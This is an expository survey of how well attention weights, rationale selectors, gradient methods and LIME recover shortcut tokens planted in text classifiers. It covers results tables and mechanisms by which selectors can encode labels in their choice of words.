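Many text models use attention, which combines the lists of numbers representing the words into a weighted average. People often treat the weights as a measure of importance, because a word with a larger weight contributes more to the average. Zhou and colleagues tested this interpretation on the same three datasets.

In their classifier, each word begins as a list of 200 numbers. A network that reads the text in both directions turns it into a new list hᵢ of 400 numbers. The attention part then computes

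kᵢ = tanh(linear function of hᵢ)

bᵢ = q · kᵢ

aᵢ = exp(bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(bⱼ)

h = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ

Here q is a list of numbers that the model learns in training and uses for every text. The dot product q · kᵢ gives word i a score. The third line turns the scores into positive weights aᵢ that add up to 1. The last line computes the weighted average h, from which a final layer predicts the label. Because the weights add up to 1, the attribution share of the articles is the sum of their weights.

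When every article was informative, the classifier was over 97% accurate, so nearly all the weight should have been on the articles. They made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the weight. In plots of individual reviews, the articles stood out only from the words right next to them, or not at all.

One run could be unrepresentative, so Zhou and colleagues trained ten more models on each dataset. The table compares each group's share of the words with its mean share of attention over the 11 runs.

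| Dataset | Group of words | Share of the words | Mean share of attention | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All articles informative | Informative articles | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 |
| All articles informative | Other words | 92.1% | 89.7% | 2.4 |
| First half informative | Informative articles | 4.1% | 15.9% | 25.7 |
| First half informative | Non-correlating articles | 3.8% | 5.9% | 4.0 |
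| First half informative | Other words | 92.1% | 78.2% | 24.7 |
| Second half informative | Informative articles | 3.8% | 12.0% | 8.4 |
| Second half informative | Non-correlating articles | 4.1% | 12.6% | 9.3 |
| Second half informative | Other words | 92.1% | 75.4% | 16.7 |

When all the articles are informative, they get more attention than expected by chance. The gap is 2.4 percentage points, more than three times the standard error of the mean (about 0.7 points). But a typical article has only about 1.3 times the average weight, far too little for a reader to notice.

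When only the first half is informative, the standard deviation for the informative articles, 25.7 points, is larger than the mean. One run at about 90% and ten runs averaging 8.5% would give almost the same mean and standard deviation. In the review that Zhou and colleagues plotted, the first model trained on this dataset put its attention almost exclusively on informative articles, but the pattern did not persist in later runs. Someone who had trained only that first model would have concluded that attention works very well.

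When only the second half is informative, an informative article gets about 3.2 times the average attention weight and a non-correlating article about 3.1 times. Attention was higher on articles, but it didn't show which half mattered, even though the models must have distinguished the halves to be so accurate.

### Why attention can miss words the model uses

The selectors found the articles almost perfectly in the simpler dataset, while attention hardly found them. One likely reason is that a selector can pass on only a limited number of words, but attention has no such limit. A model using attention can give most of the weight to irrelevant words and still recover the information from the rest.

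Suppose that one number in each word's list is +1 for "the", −1 for "a" and 0 for all other words. If the articles have a total weight of 0.1, this number is +0.1 or −0.1 in the weighted average. The final layer can multiply it by 50 to get +5 or −5, which gives the right label a probability of 99.3%. Moving more weight to the articles would then barely reduce the training loss.

The model can also use an article through neighboring words, because each word's list already reflects the words around it. In "the foam", the list for "foam" can contain information about "the". A large weight on "foam" might then accurately show where the classifier got its information, but it would not measure the importance of the word "foam" itself.

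The paper on interlocking also gives a theoretical reason to distrust soft weights. In its example, a text has two sentences, one of which is better evidence for the label. If a model must choose one sentence, its error is lowest when it picks the better one, but if it can divide its attention, its error may be lowest when it gives the weaker sentence more weight, because any division lets it use both.

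Earlier studies had cast doubt on attention as an explanation, but without a known right answer to check it against. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes a 2019 study by Jain and Wallace, who found that attention weights did not correlate consistently with other measures of importance. They also found that shuffling or deliberately altering the weights often produced similar output. Neither finding is conclusive, because the other measures may be wrong, and getting the same answer from different weights doesn't prove that the model didn't use the original ones.

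Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, changed the attention weights of trained classifiers and measured the effect on their predictions. Higher weights tended to have larger effects, but rankings based on gradients often predicted the effects better. Serrano concludes that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. The results of the articles experiment are consistent with this, in a case where the right answer is known. Attention was better than chance on average, but not good enough to reveal a simple rule that the model had learned.

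### Is one informative word enough?

Zhou and colleagues hold that a select-then-predict model should select at least one informative article at any selection rate, and ideally as many as possible.

An accurate model will almost always meet the minimum standard. Suppose a share h of the selections include an informative article. If the predictor gets all of those reviews right and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is h + (1 − h)/2, so an accuracy of 97% requires h to be at least 94%. A selector could escape this limit by encoding the label in its choice of words, but Zhou and colleagues did not identify encoding in these experiments. When an accurate model meets the standard, we therefore learn little beyond what its accuracy already showed. Even the faulty model that selected "enjoyed" met the standard in most reviews.

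Low recall is not necessarily a fault either, since one article is enough to determine the label in the simpler dataset. An average review has about 11 articles, and if the selector gives the predictor only a single "the", the predictor can't have used the other ten. Recall then measures how much of the available evidence the selection covers, not whether the selection is faithful to the predictor.

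Recall can also mislead for explanations of a model that reads the whole text. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on images with informative objects both in the center and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. An explanation that marked only those would be right, but its recall against all the informative objects would be below 1. The paper therefore designs the network as well as the data, so that the tester knows exactly which features the network uses. It acknowledges that results on such networks may not be representative of trained ones.

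For a developer looking for an unknown shortcut, precision is probably more important than recall. If a method highlights only one "the" or "a" in each of fifty reviews, the developer will soon suspect the articles. If it also highlights eleven ordinary words in each review, the articles are easy to overlook, however many of them it highlights.

### How harmful is a selected word that the predictor ignores?

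The predictor is designed to receive only the selected words, but it may not use all of them. Zhou and colleagues compare two explanations that allow equally accurate predictions. One contains only the informative words and all of them, while the second contains very few informative words and many useless ones. Both are correct in the sense that the model made its prediction from the selected words, but the second obscures how the model reached it.

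Zhou and colleagues think that non-correlating articles mislead more than other irrelevant words do. They are right about a reader who already suspects the articles. Such a reader would get the rule slightly wrong by thinking it applies to the whole review.

For an unsuspecting reader, "enjoyed" seems more harmful than a stray "the". It offers a sensible reason for a positive label, so the reader has no cause to look further, whereas "the" at least draws attention to the kind of word that matters. Plausibility again conflicts with faithfulness here, and precision doesn't reflect this difference because each word counts as one mistake. The harm also depends on what the reader has been told. Someone who knows that the highlights are only the predictor's input, and that some may be irrelevant, will draw a weaker conclusion than someone who takes each highlighted word as a reason.

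Zhou and colleagues suggest pruning the selections after training to remove useless words. A simple method would drop every word whose removal from the full selection leaves the prediction unchanged. This would go wrong in the articles data. If three copies of "the" are selected, removing any one of them changes nothing, so the method would drop all three. Pruning would have to remove words one at a time and recheck the prediction after each removal. It would then leave a single "the", which has perfect precision and low recall.

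### Newer selectors

Zhou and colleagues released these results in 2021 and published them at the AAAI conference in 2022. The selectors date from 2016 and 2019, and the attention model used a small network rather than a pretrained language model. *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models* (Zhou, 2023) includes the text experiments with the same models and figures. No one appears to have published a repeat of the articles experiment with newer selectors.

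A related test adds punctuation instead of articles. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) used it on film reviews, putting a comma or a period at the beginning of each sentence with a probability that depended on the label. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) adapted it to beer reviews, with one mark at the beginning of each review, and tested six BERT-based selectors. Positive reviews began with a comma, and negative reviews with a period, 80% of the time. The selectors picked 10% of the words.

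In this test, a good selector should avoid the injected punctuation, which is the reverse of the articles experiment. The reviews keep their original labels, so their words still predict the rating, and the researchers treat the punctuation as a false clue. They call their measure the false discovery rate, but it is the percentage of the injected marks that the selector picks, or recall against the injected features in the terms used for the articles. They measured accuracy on reviews without the added marks.

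| Selector | Marks selected, aroma | Accuracy, aroma | Marks selected, palate | Accuracy, palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2016 design | 97.4% | 79.0% | 55.7% | 72.0% |
| Information bottleneck (2020) | 97.6% | 80.2% | 23.2% | 75.2% |
| Invariant rationalization (2020) | 40.3% | 84.0% | 7.2% | 76.5% |
| A2R (2021) | 60.7% | 82.0% | 39.7% | 73.5% |
| Folded rationalization (2022) | 41.2% | 84.5% | 11.6% | 76.2% |
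| Causal rationalization (2023) | 37.9% | 85.0% | 3.0% | 73.0% |

Results differ widely between designs, and also between the two ratings for a single design. A selector's result on one task is therefore a poor guide to its result on another, even when the reviews and planted marks are the same.

The table does not show which selectors are more faithful. If a predictor relies on the comma, a faithful selection has to include it, so leaving it out is good only if the predictor doesn't use it. For the 2016 design, there is some evidence that the predictor used the marks less than the selections suggest. The design selected 97.4% of the marks for aroma, yet it correctly classified 79.0% of the reviews without them, compared with 82.4% for the same design trained on unaltered reviews. The marks may have lowered its accuracy somewhat, but the predictor can't have depended on them for most of its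 answers. Without label reassignment, the test cannot distinguish faithfully selecting a clue the predictor uses from selecting a word that hardly affects its answer.

The causal method in the last row is meant to discourage useless selections during training. It takes a sample of the selected words, compares the probability of the correct label with and without each one, and rewards the selector when the difference is large. An ignored word adds no reward, but a word that matters only as one of several equivalent clues also adds little, so on the articles data this reward might favor a single article over the full set.

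*Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) tests select-then-predict models for a different fault, in which the selected words act as a code between the selector and its original predictor. Holvoet gives the selected words to a separately trained predictor and measures the drop in accuracy. A large drop suggests such a code.

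## Scoring word rankings cut off at the top: gradients, integrated gradients and LIME

A ranking method scores every word for a classifier that receives the whole text. If a tester has injected tokens that the classifier needs, those tokens should rank highest. Bastings and colleagues tested four families of scoring methods this way and found that small set-up choices could change the results considerably for three of them.

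### Gradients and gradient times input

The classifier turns each token i into a list of numbers xᵢ and computes a raw score f for the predicted label. The gradient for token i, written gᵢ, lists the rate at which f responds to a small change in each number of xᵢ. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, adapted this measure from image networks. They approximated the network near the given text with a linear function and used the size of each coefficient to measure importance.

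To rank tokens, a user has to reduce each list to one number. If gᵢⱼ is the jth number of the gradient and d is the length of the list, the usual choices are

average = (1/d) Σⱼ gᵢⱼ

L1 norm = Σⱼ |gᵢⱼ|

L2 norm = √(Σⱼ gᵢⱼ²)

gradient times input = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

The norms are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word counted for or against the label, as Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) note in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. The other two can be negative.

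*Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) derives gradient times input by treating a word's presence as a number that is 1 for the actual text. The rate at which f changes with that number is the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding.

All of these scores measure only the effects of tiny changes to the input. Li and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network that correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative. The gradients emphasized only the second clause, which the network labeled positive when it stood alone. The first clause must therefore have mattered, even though its gradients were small.

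### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero for a feature that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b to the actual input:

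scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ gᵢ(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1, …, m

Here m is the number of steps, and the dot again multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The property that the scores add up to f(x) − f(b) is called completeness.

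Completeness does not guarantee that every necessary feature gets credit. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, although the output would be 0 if x₂ were 0. Shapley values would give each feature a score of 0.5. A shortcut that requires two tokens has a similar structure.

The user also has to choose a baseline that represents missing information. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture. For text, they recommend a vector of zeros for every token, because training tends to give unimportant words vectors close to zero, though they acknowledge that such an input is not a valid text. Others replace each word with a mask token, a padding token or the token for unknown words.

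### LIME

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many copies of the text, remove random words from each and record the classifier's output. Then they fit a linear model g to those outputs by minimizing

Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum covers the altered copies z. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The linear model g adds up one coefficient for each word still present, and these coefficients are the words' scores. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of words in the linear model to K, so their explanation is already a selection of words.

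Lopardo and colleagues give a formula for the coefficients when there are many copies of nearly equal weight. A word's coefficient is three times the difference between the average output over copies that keep it and the mean of those averages over all words. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 whenever "zeroa" is in a long text and 0 otherwise. The output averages 1 over copies that keep "zeroa" and about 2/3 over copies that keep some other given word, because those copies tend to have lost few words and so often keep "zeroa" too. "Zeroa" therefore gets a coefficient of about 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, and the other words get about 0.

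If the classifier needs two tokens, the averages are 2/3 for either token and 1/2 for the other words, so each token gets only 3 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 0.5. LIME then generally needs more copies to separate the tokens from random variation. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023), a study of LIME on text, found that LIME's explanations were unstable with few copies. Longer documents generally need more copies.

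LIME's scores also depend on what replaces a removed word. In the attention model that Lopardo and colleagues analyze, a word's LIME coefficient is near zero if the replacement token contributes about as much to the output as the word did. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes gradients and word removal as having complementary weaknesses: a gradient doesn't necessarily predict the effect of removing a word, and removing words can produce inputs unlike the training data.

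### Precision at k and mean rank

To turn scores into a selection, Bastings and colleagues sort the tokens and keep the top k, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. That is one for the single token, and two for the token in context and the ordered pair. If F_C(x) is the set of shortcut tokens in text x, precision at k is the average over the test texts of

|top_k(x) ∩ F_C(x)| / k

Because k always equals the number of correct words, precision equals recall and a perfect ranking scores 1. Developers looking for an unknown shortcut don't know this number, so they can't use it to set k.

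The second measure, mean rank, is the average number of tokens a reader must go through, starting from the top of the ranking, to cover the whole shortcut. Suppose a 60-word film review contains "zeroa" and later "onea", and their order determines the label. The reader must then go down the ranking until both tokens have appeared.

| Position of "zeroa" | Position of "onea" | Precision at 2 | Rank |
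|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In the second row, the reader finds "zeroa" at once but has to go through 30 words to find "onea". A reader who stops earlier may wrongly conclude that "zeroa" alone gives the label 0. The third row has the same precision, but a reader who looks at one extra word finds the whole pair.

### Results on BERT

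The tests used three datasets: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (full film reviews) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments). Combining these with three types of shortcut gave nine settings for each kind of network. The table gives precision for BERT. "Context" means the token in context, and "order" means the ordered pair. Integrated gradients used the raw score and 1,000 steps with the mask token. With the padding token, 100 and 1,000 steps gave nearly the same results.

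| Method | SST-2 single | SST-2 context | SST-2 order | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB order | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
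| Integrated gradients, mask token | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, padding token | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| LIME, unknown-word token, 100 copies | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| LIME, unknown-word token, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

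Taking the L2 norm of the gradients gave almost perfect precision everywhere except on the token in context in IMDB, and the L1 norm gave the same results. Averaging the same gradients cut precision to about 0.4. This step therefore has a large effect, yet writers might easily omit it when describing a method.

Judging by the mean ranks, taking the average seems to have put the token near the top or near the bottom of the ranking, depending on whether its positive or negative components were larger, and the cut-off counted only the cases near the top. In SST-2, the single token had a mean rank of 12. It came first in 41% of the texts, so its average rank in the others must have been about 20, in sentences that average 20 tokens.

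Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) used the average in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* because they wanted to distinguish positive from negative influence. They cited the comparison by Atanasova and colleagues as evidence that averaging works. That comparison relied on agreement with human annotations, masking and similar measures, without injected words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues added "dragon" to positive and "lizard" to negative texts in 30% of the SST training data. The added word ranked first in only 12.1% of cases with gradients and 13.5% with integrated gradients.

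Bastings and colleagues attribute these low figures to averaging. That is probably only part of the reason, because they found 41% of single tokens in SST-2 with averaged gradients. Pezeshkpour and colleagues added words that agreed with the existing sentiment, so their model could also have used the original text, and some of the apparent failures may have been correct explanations.

### Results on the LSTM

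The order of the methods changed on the LSTM. For integrated gradients, the table gives results with the raw score and 100 steps.

| Method | SST-2 single | SST-2 context | SST-2 order | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB order | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
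| Gradient, average | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word token | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| LIME, unknown-word token, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
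| LIME, words deleted, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Random ranking | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The L2 norm, the best choice for BERT, found only about half of the tokens in all six two-token settings. Bastings and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy by carrying information past each layer unchanged.

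On the LSTM, gradient times input found the token every time when the shortcut was a single token, so a tester who tried only that shortcut would have called the method perfect. For the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB, its precision was 0.35. The mean rank there was 212, compared with 161 for a random ranking, so at least one of the shortcut's two tokens often ranked near the bottom. Gradient times input gives signed scores, and the low-ranked token may have had a large negative one. Ranking by absolute value might have found it.

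Mean rank also changes the comparison between methods.

| Mean rank | SST-2 single | SST-2 context | SST-2 order | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB order | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: gradient, L2 norm | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| BERT: LIME, unknown-word token, 3,000 copies | 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 97 | 56 | 1 | 77 | 21 |
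| LSTM: gradient, L2 norm | 1 | 11 | 15 | 1 | 22 | 50 | 2 | 26 | 13 |
| LSTM: gradient times input | 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 212 | 24 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| LSTM: integrated gradients, zeros | 1 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 118 | 97 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| LSTM: random ranking | 11 | 16 | 17 | 120 | 161 | 162 | 27 | 36 | 36 |

For the token in context in IMDB, integrated gradients had higher precision on the LSTM than the L2 norm (0.67 against 0.50), but a reader would have needed 118 words from its ranking to find both tokens, compared with 22 from the L2 norm's. The cut-off matters a lot for the single token in Toxicity, which the L2 norm put first in only 37% of texts. The token's mean rank was 2, so a selection of three words would usually have included it.

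### Baselines, copies and replacement tokens

With BERT, changing the baseline of integrated gradients from the mask token to the padding token reduced precision on the single token from 0.99 to 0.28 in IMDB but raised it from 0.71 to 0.79 in SST-2.

With the recommended baseline of zeros, integrated gradients had exactly the same precision on BERT as gradient times input in all nine settings. This is probably because BERT first rescales each token's list of numbers to a standard mean and spread, so shrinking all the lists toward zero doesn't change the output until they reach zero. The gradients along the path then differ only in size, so averaging them doesn't change the ranking.

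Using more steps in integrated gradients rarely helped. For the other gradient methods, taking the gradient of the label's probability instead of its raw score made little difference, because this multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor. In integrated gradients, that factor varies along the path, which changes the average gradient. With the mask token as the baseline and 1,000 steps, precision on the single token in Toxicity was 0.70 using the raw score and 0.28 using the probability.

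LIME improved with more perturbed copies of the input, mostly between 100 and 1,000. On BERT, precision for the ordered pair in IMDB rose from 0.44 with 100 copies to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000. For the token in context in Toxicity, precision stayed low even with more copies, rising only from 0.54 to 0.59.

The best way to replace or delete words depended on the network and the data. For the token in context in SST-2, LIME on BERT scored 0.88 with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 with deletion. Bastings and colleagues think the unknown-word token did better than the mask token because BERT saw it while learning the task. On the LSTM, deletion worked better for the token in context in Toxicity, scoring 0.96 against 0.85.

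For BERT classifiers that take a single text, Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm, which also takes little compute because it needs only one gradient calculation per text. For other models, it is safest to test the exact configuration on the same kind of model and the type of shortcut that the developer suspects. A sufficient description of what someone tested includes the baseline, the number of steps and the choice between raw score and probability for integrated gradients, and the number of copies and the replacement token for LIME.

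### Artificial tokens and single runs

One objection to these results is that "zeroa" and "onea" are unlike real words, and the L2 norm might be high for any unusual token, even one that the model ignores. Bastings and colleagues do not report scores that rule this out. A tester could check this by scoring the lone tokens in the two-token settings, where they have no effect on the label.

Real shortcuts can also be much rarer than the injected ones, which appeared in complete form in one sixth of the training texts. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, argue that earlier injection studies cover only extreme cases. They tied actors' names to sentiment in film reviews and trained GPT-2, an early generative language model. With names in only 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points when the name contradicted the review. At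 1%, the model misclassified every such review. A model can therefore learn a shortcut from far fewer examples, but it may then combine the shortcut with other evidence, which makes the correct ranking less certain.

Naturally occurring shortcuts have the same problem. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested 100 IMDB reviews that contained numerical ratings. Gradients put a rating among the top five tokens in 64% of them, and integrated gradients did so in 78%. Reversing the rating changed the predicted label in only 34% of the reviews, so it is unclear how many should have had the rating near the top. Using artificial tokens makes the right answer clearer but the test somewhat less realistic.

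Each result also comes from a single training run, and the attention experiments on beer reviews showed how misleading a single run can be. This is less of a concern for the L2 result for BERT, which held in nine separately trained models. The precision of 0.35 for gradient times input comes from one model, and differences of a few points between methods may be due to chance.

A word selection can score perfectly and still omit part of the explanation. For the ordered pair, the correct selection contains "zeroa" and "onea" whichever label the model predicts, so it shows which tokens matter but not that their order decides the label.

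These are 2022 results for English texts with two possible labels. The BERT model had 109 million parameters and the LSTM 5.4 million, both small by current standards. Bastings and colleagues caution that models of another size or depth may give different results, so anyone explaining a larger model would have to run the comparison again.

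## When the choice of words gives away the label

The selector in a select-then-predict model processes the whole text before it picks any words. This allows encoding, in which the selector infers the label and passes it to the predictor through its choice of words, regardless of what those words mean. In the invented example below, the selector picks the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one.

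| Review | Label | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|
| this film was a delight from start to finish | positive | "this" and eight blanks |
| this film was a bore from start to finish | negative | eight blanks and "finish" |

The predictor only needs to answer "positive" when the selected word is the first in the review and "negative" when it is the last. It will then be right whenever the selector has classified the whole review correctly. Both reviews contain both words, so neither word gives any information about the film. Given only the first word of the second review, the predictor would answer "positive".

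The bottleneck guarantee still holds, because the predictor received a single word. But the predictor also received the pattern of blanks, which encodes the label. Deleting the unselected words would hide the positions but not solve the problem, since the predictor could learn that "this" means positive and "finish" means negative.

Jacovi and Goldberg call such selections Trojan explanations, because they carry information in a way the reader doesn't expect. Besides codes based on position, they describe arbitrary codes based on tokens, such as selecting commas for one label and periods for the other. A selector can also mark evidence for only one label, so that the predictor chooses the other by default when it receives none. Whether that is misleading depends on the reader. Many people would accept "the review contains no criticism" as a reason for a positive label, but highlighting words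 in the review can't show this reason.

Planted words can expose some of these codes. In the beer reviews with planted articles, a selector that marks "this" and "finish" would have a precision close to zero, because neither word is an article. But a selector could instead mark the first article for one label and the last article for the other. Its precision would be perfect, because every word it selected would be an article.

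### Why joint training permits a code

The usual training objective penalizes each selected word but doesn't distinguish between a word that is evidence and a word that serves as a signal.

In the invented sentence "murky brown but smells great", selecting only "murky" scored −0.155 at a penalty of 0.05 per word. With all five words, the predictor gave "negative" a probability of 0.93. Suppose the selector instead picks one word whose position signals the label that the full text supports. The predictor can then give "negative" a probability of 0.93 from that one word, and the score is log 0.93 − 0.05, or −0.123, which is higher than the score for selecting "murky" for its meaning.

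Jethani and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the text fully determines the label, and there are no more labels than words, the best-scoring selector never marks more than one word. A text of D words has D + 1 masks with at most one word, counting the empty mask, so each label can have its own. Any longer selection incurs a larger penalty without improving the prediction.

They extend the result to labels that the text doesn't fully determine, where the mask can encode a probability. A 145-word beer review has 10,586 masks with at most two words, so the choice of mask could convey the probability of "negative" to about four decimal places.

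These lemmas describe the best possible score, which training may not reach. A code is useless until the predictor can decode it, which the predictor can't learn to do until the selector starts using the code. In the experiments on handwritten digits, L2X learned its one-pixel code, and another jointly trained model marked very few pixels, or none, for the digits 1 and 7. But INVASE mostly marked the same pixels whatever the digit was, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimization.

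### Features that only decide which others matter

Joint training can also hide part of the evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. When the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart are informative. A normal level suggests that the pain has another cause, and a chest X-ray may then be more useful. Troponin is a control-flow feature, meaning that its value determines which other features matter.

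A selector can use the troponin level to choose between the two images and then select only the chosen image. The predictor can infer the level from the kind of image it receives, so selecting troponin as well would increase the penalty without improving accuracy. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best-scoring selector leaves out such features whenever each branch of the decision uses a different set of features. The doctor would see a highlighted X-ray with no sign that a blood test had determined its relevance.

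They tested this on artificial data with eleven random numbers per case. The sign of the eleventh decided which of the others affected the label, so a correct selection always had to include it. Across three datasets, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. REAL-X selected it every time, but INVASE's accuracy was within about a percentage point of REAL-X's, so INVASE's omissions could not be detected from its accuracy.

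In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) explain why the rate is often near one half. The models replace unselected numbers with zero. If the selector hides the eleventh number only when it is negative, a zero in the predictor's input means that the number was negative. The selector can therefore leave out the number in half of all cases without losing information. In their own runs, INVASE identified the number as important about 51% of the time.

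### Words chosen after the decision

A code based on blanks or punctuation looks odd to anyone who examines enough examples. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a failure that is harder to notice, the dominant selector. This selector infers a label from one part of the text, then selects a different part that will lead the predictor to the same label.

Their hypothetical review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that in the training data "Iran" is a more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction to positive. But the selector has learned to imitate human highlights, and people avoid giving a country as a reason for disliking a film, so it marks "disappointed" instead.

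The predictor learns to use this choice as evidence of the label. Suppose 60% of all reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, but the selector marks the word only when it has already inferred a negative label from "Iran", and 95% of those reviews are negative. The predictor will then assign a 95% probability to the negative label whenever "disappointed" is marked. The system has learned to classify reviews by the country the film is about, but a developer would conclude that the model gives too much weight to an ordinary sentiment word.

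This selection is more dangerous than a highlighted comma because it is plausible. It also makes explanations less useful for disputing a decision, which is one of the uses Jacovi and Goldberg list. They imagine a long, mixed review of a book holder from which the selector marks only the word "nice". That word doesn't show whether the holder's sturdiness affected the decision, because the selector may have used every sentence in the review to choose it.

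### False correlations in clean data

In the example of the film about Iran, the training data already contained a bad clue. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a selector can create a false clue in data that has none.

Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain a period, so its presence gives no information about the label. Early in training, the selector happens to mark the period in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. When the predictor receives a period, the review is now positive 60% of the time, so it learns to lean toward "positive". This rewards the selector for marking periods in positive reviews and avoiding them in negative ones, and the initial chance difference can grow until the selection of a period encodes the label.

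The label Y is independent of the pattern T in the data, so P(Y | T) = P(Y). But the predictor learns from P(Y | T, g), where g is the selector, and the selector can make Y and T dependent. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the trained selector marked only a period in a beer review rated positive for appearance, and the predictor correctly answered "positive". They say they picked this example because it is so striking.

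Liu and colleagues also trained a selector whose only goal was to keep about 10% of each review, so it had no incentive to find useful words. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews for aroma. Another predictor, trained on full texts, reached only about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

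The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorized chance patterns in the training set, which can happen without any code. The second predictor had never trained on fragments, so its 58% may understate how much sentiment they contained. The experiment still shows that a predictor readily fits meaningless selections, which is the first step of the process Liu and colleagues describe.

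### Predicting the label from the mask

In the simplest test for a code, a tester runs the selector on many texts, keeps the masks but not the words, and trains a new classifier to predict the model's decisions from the zeros and ones. Jacovi and Goldberg did this for three kinds of select-then-predict model. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy in percent, with a dash where they couldn't get training to converge.

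| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups (discussion topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

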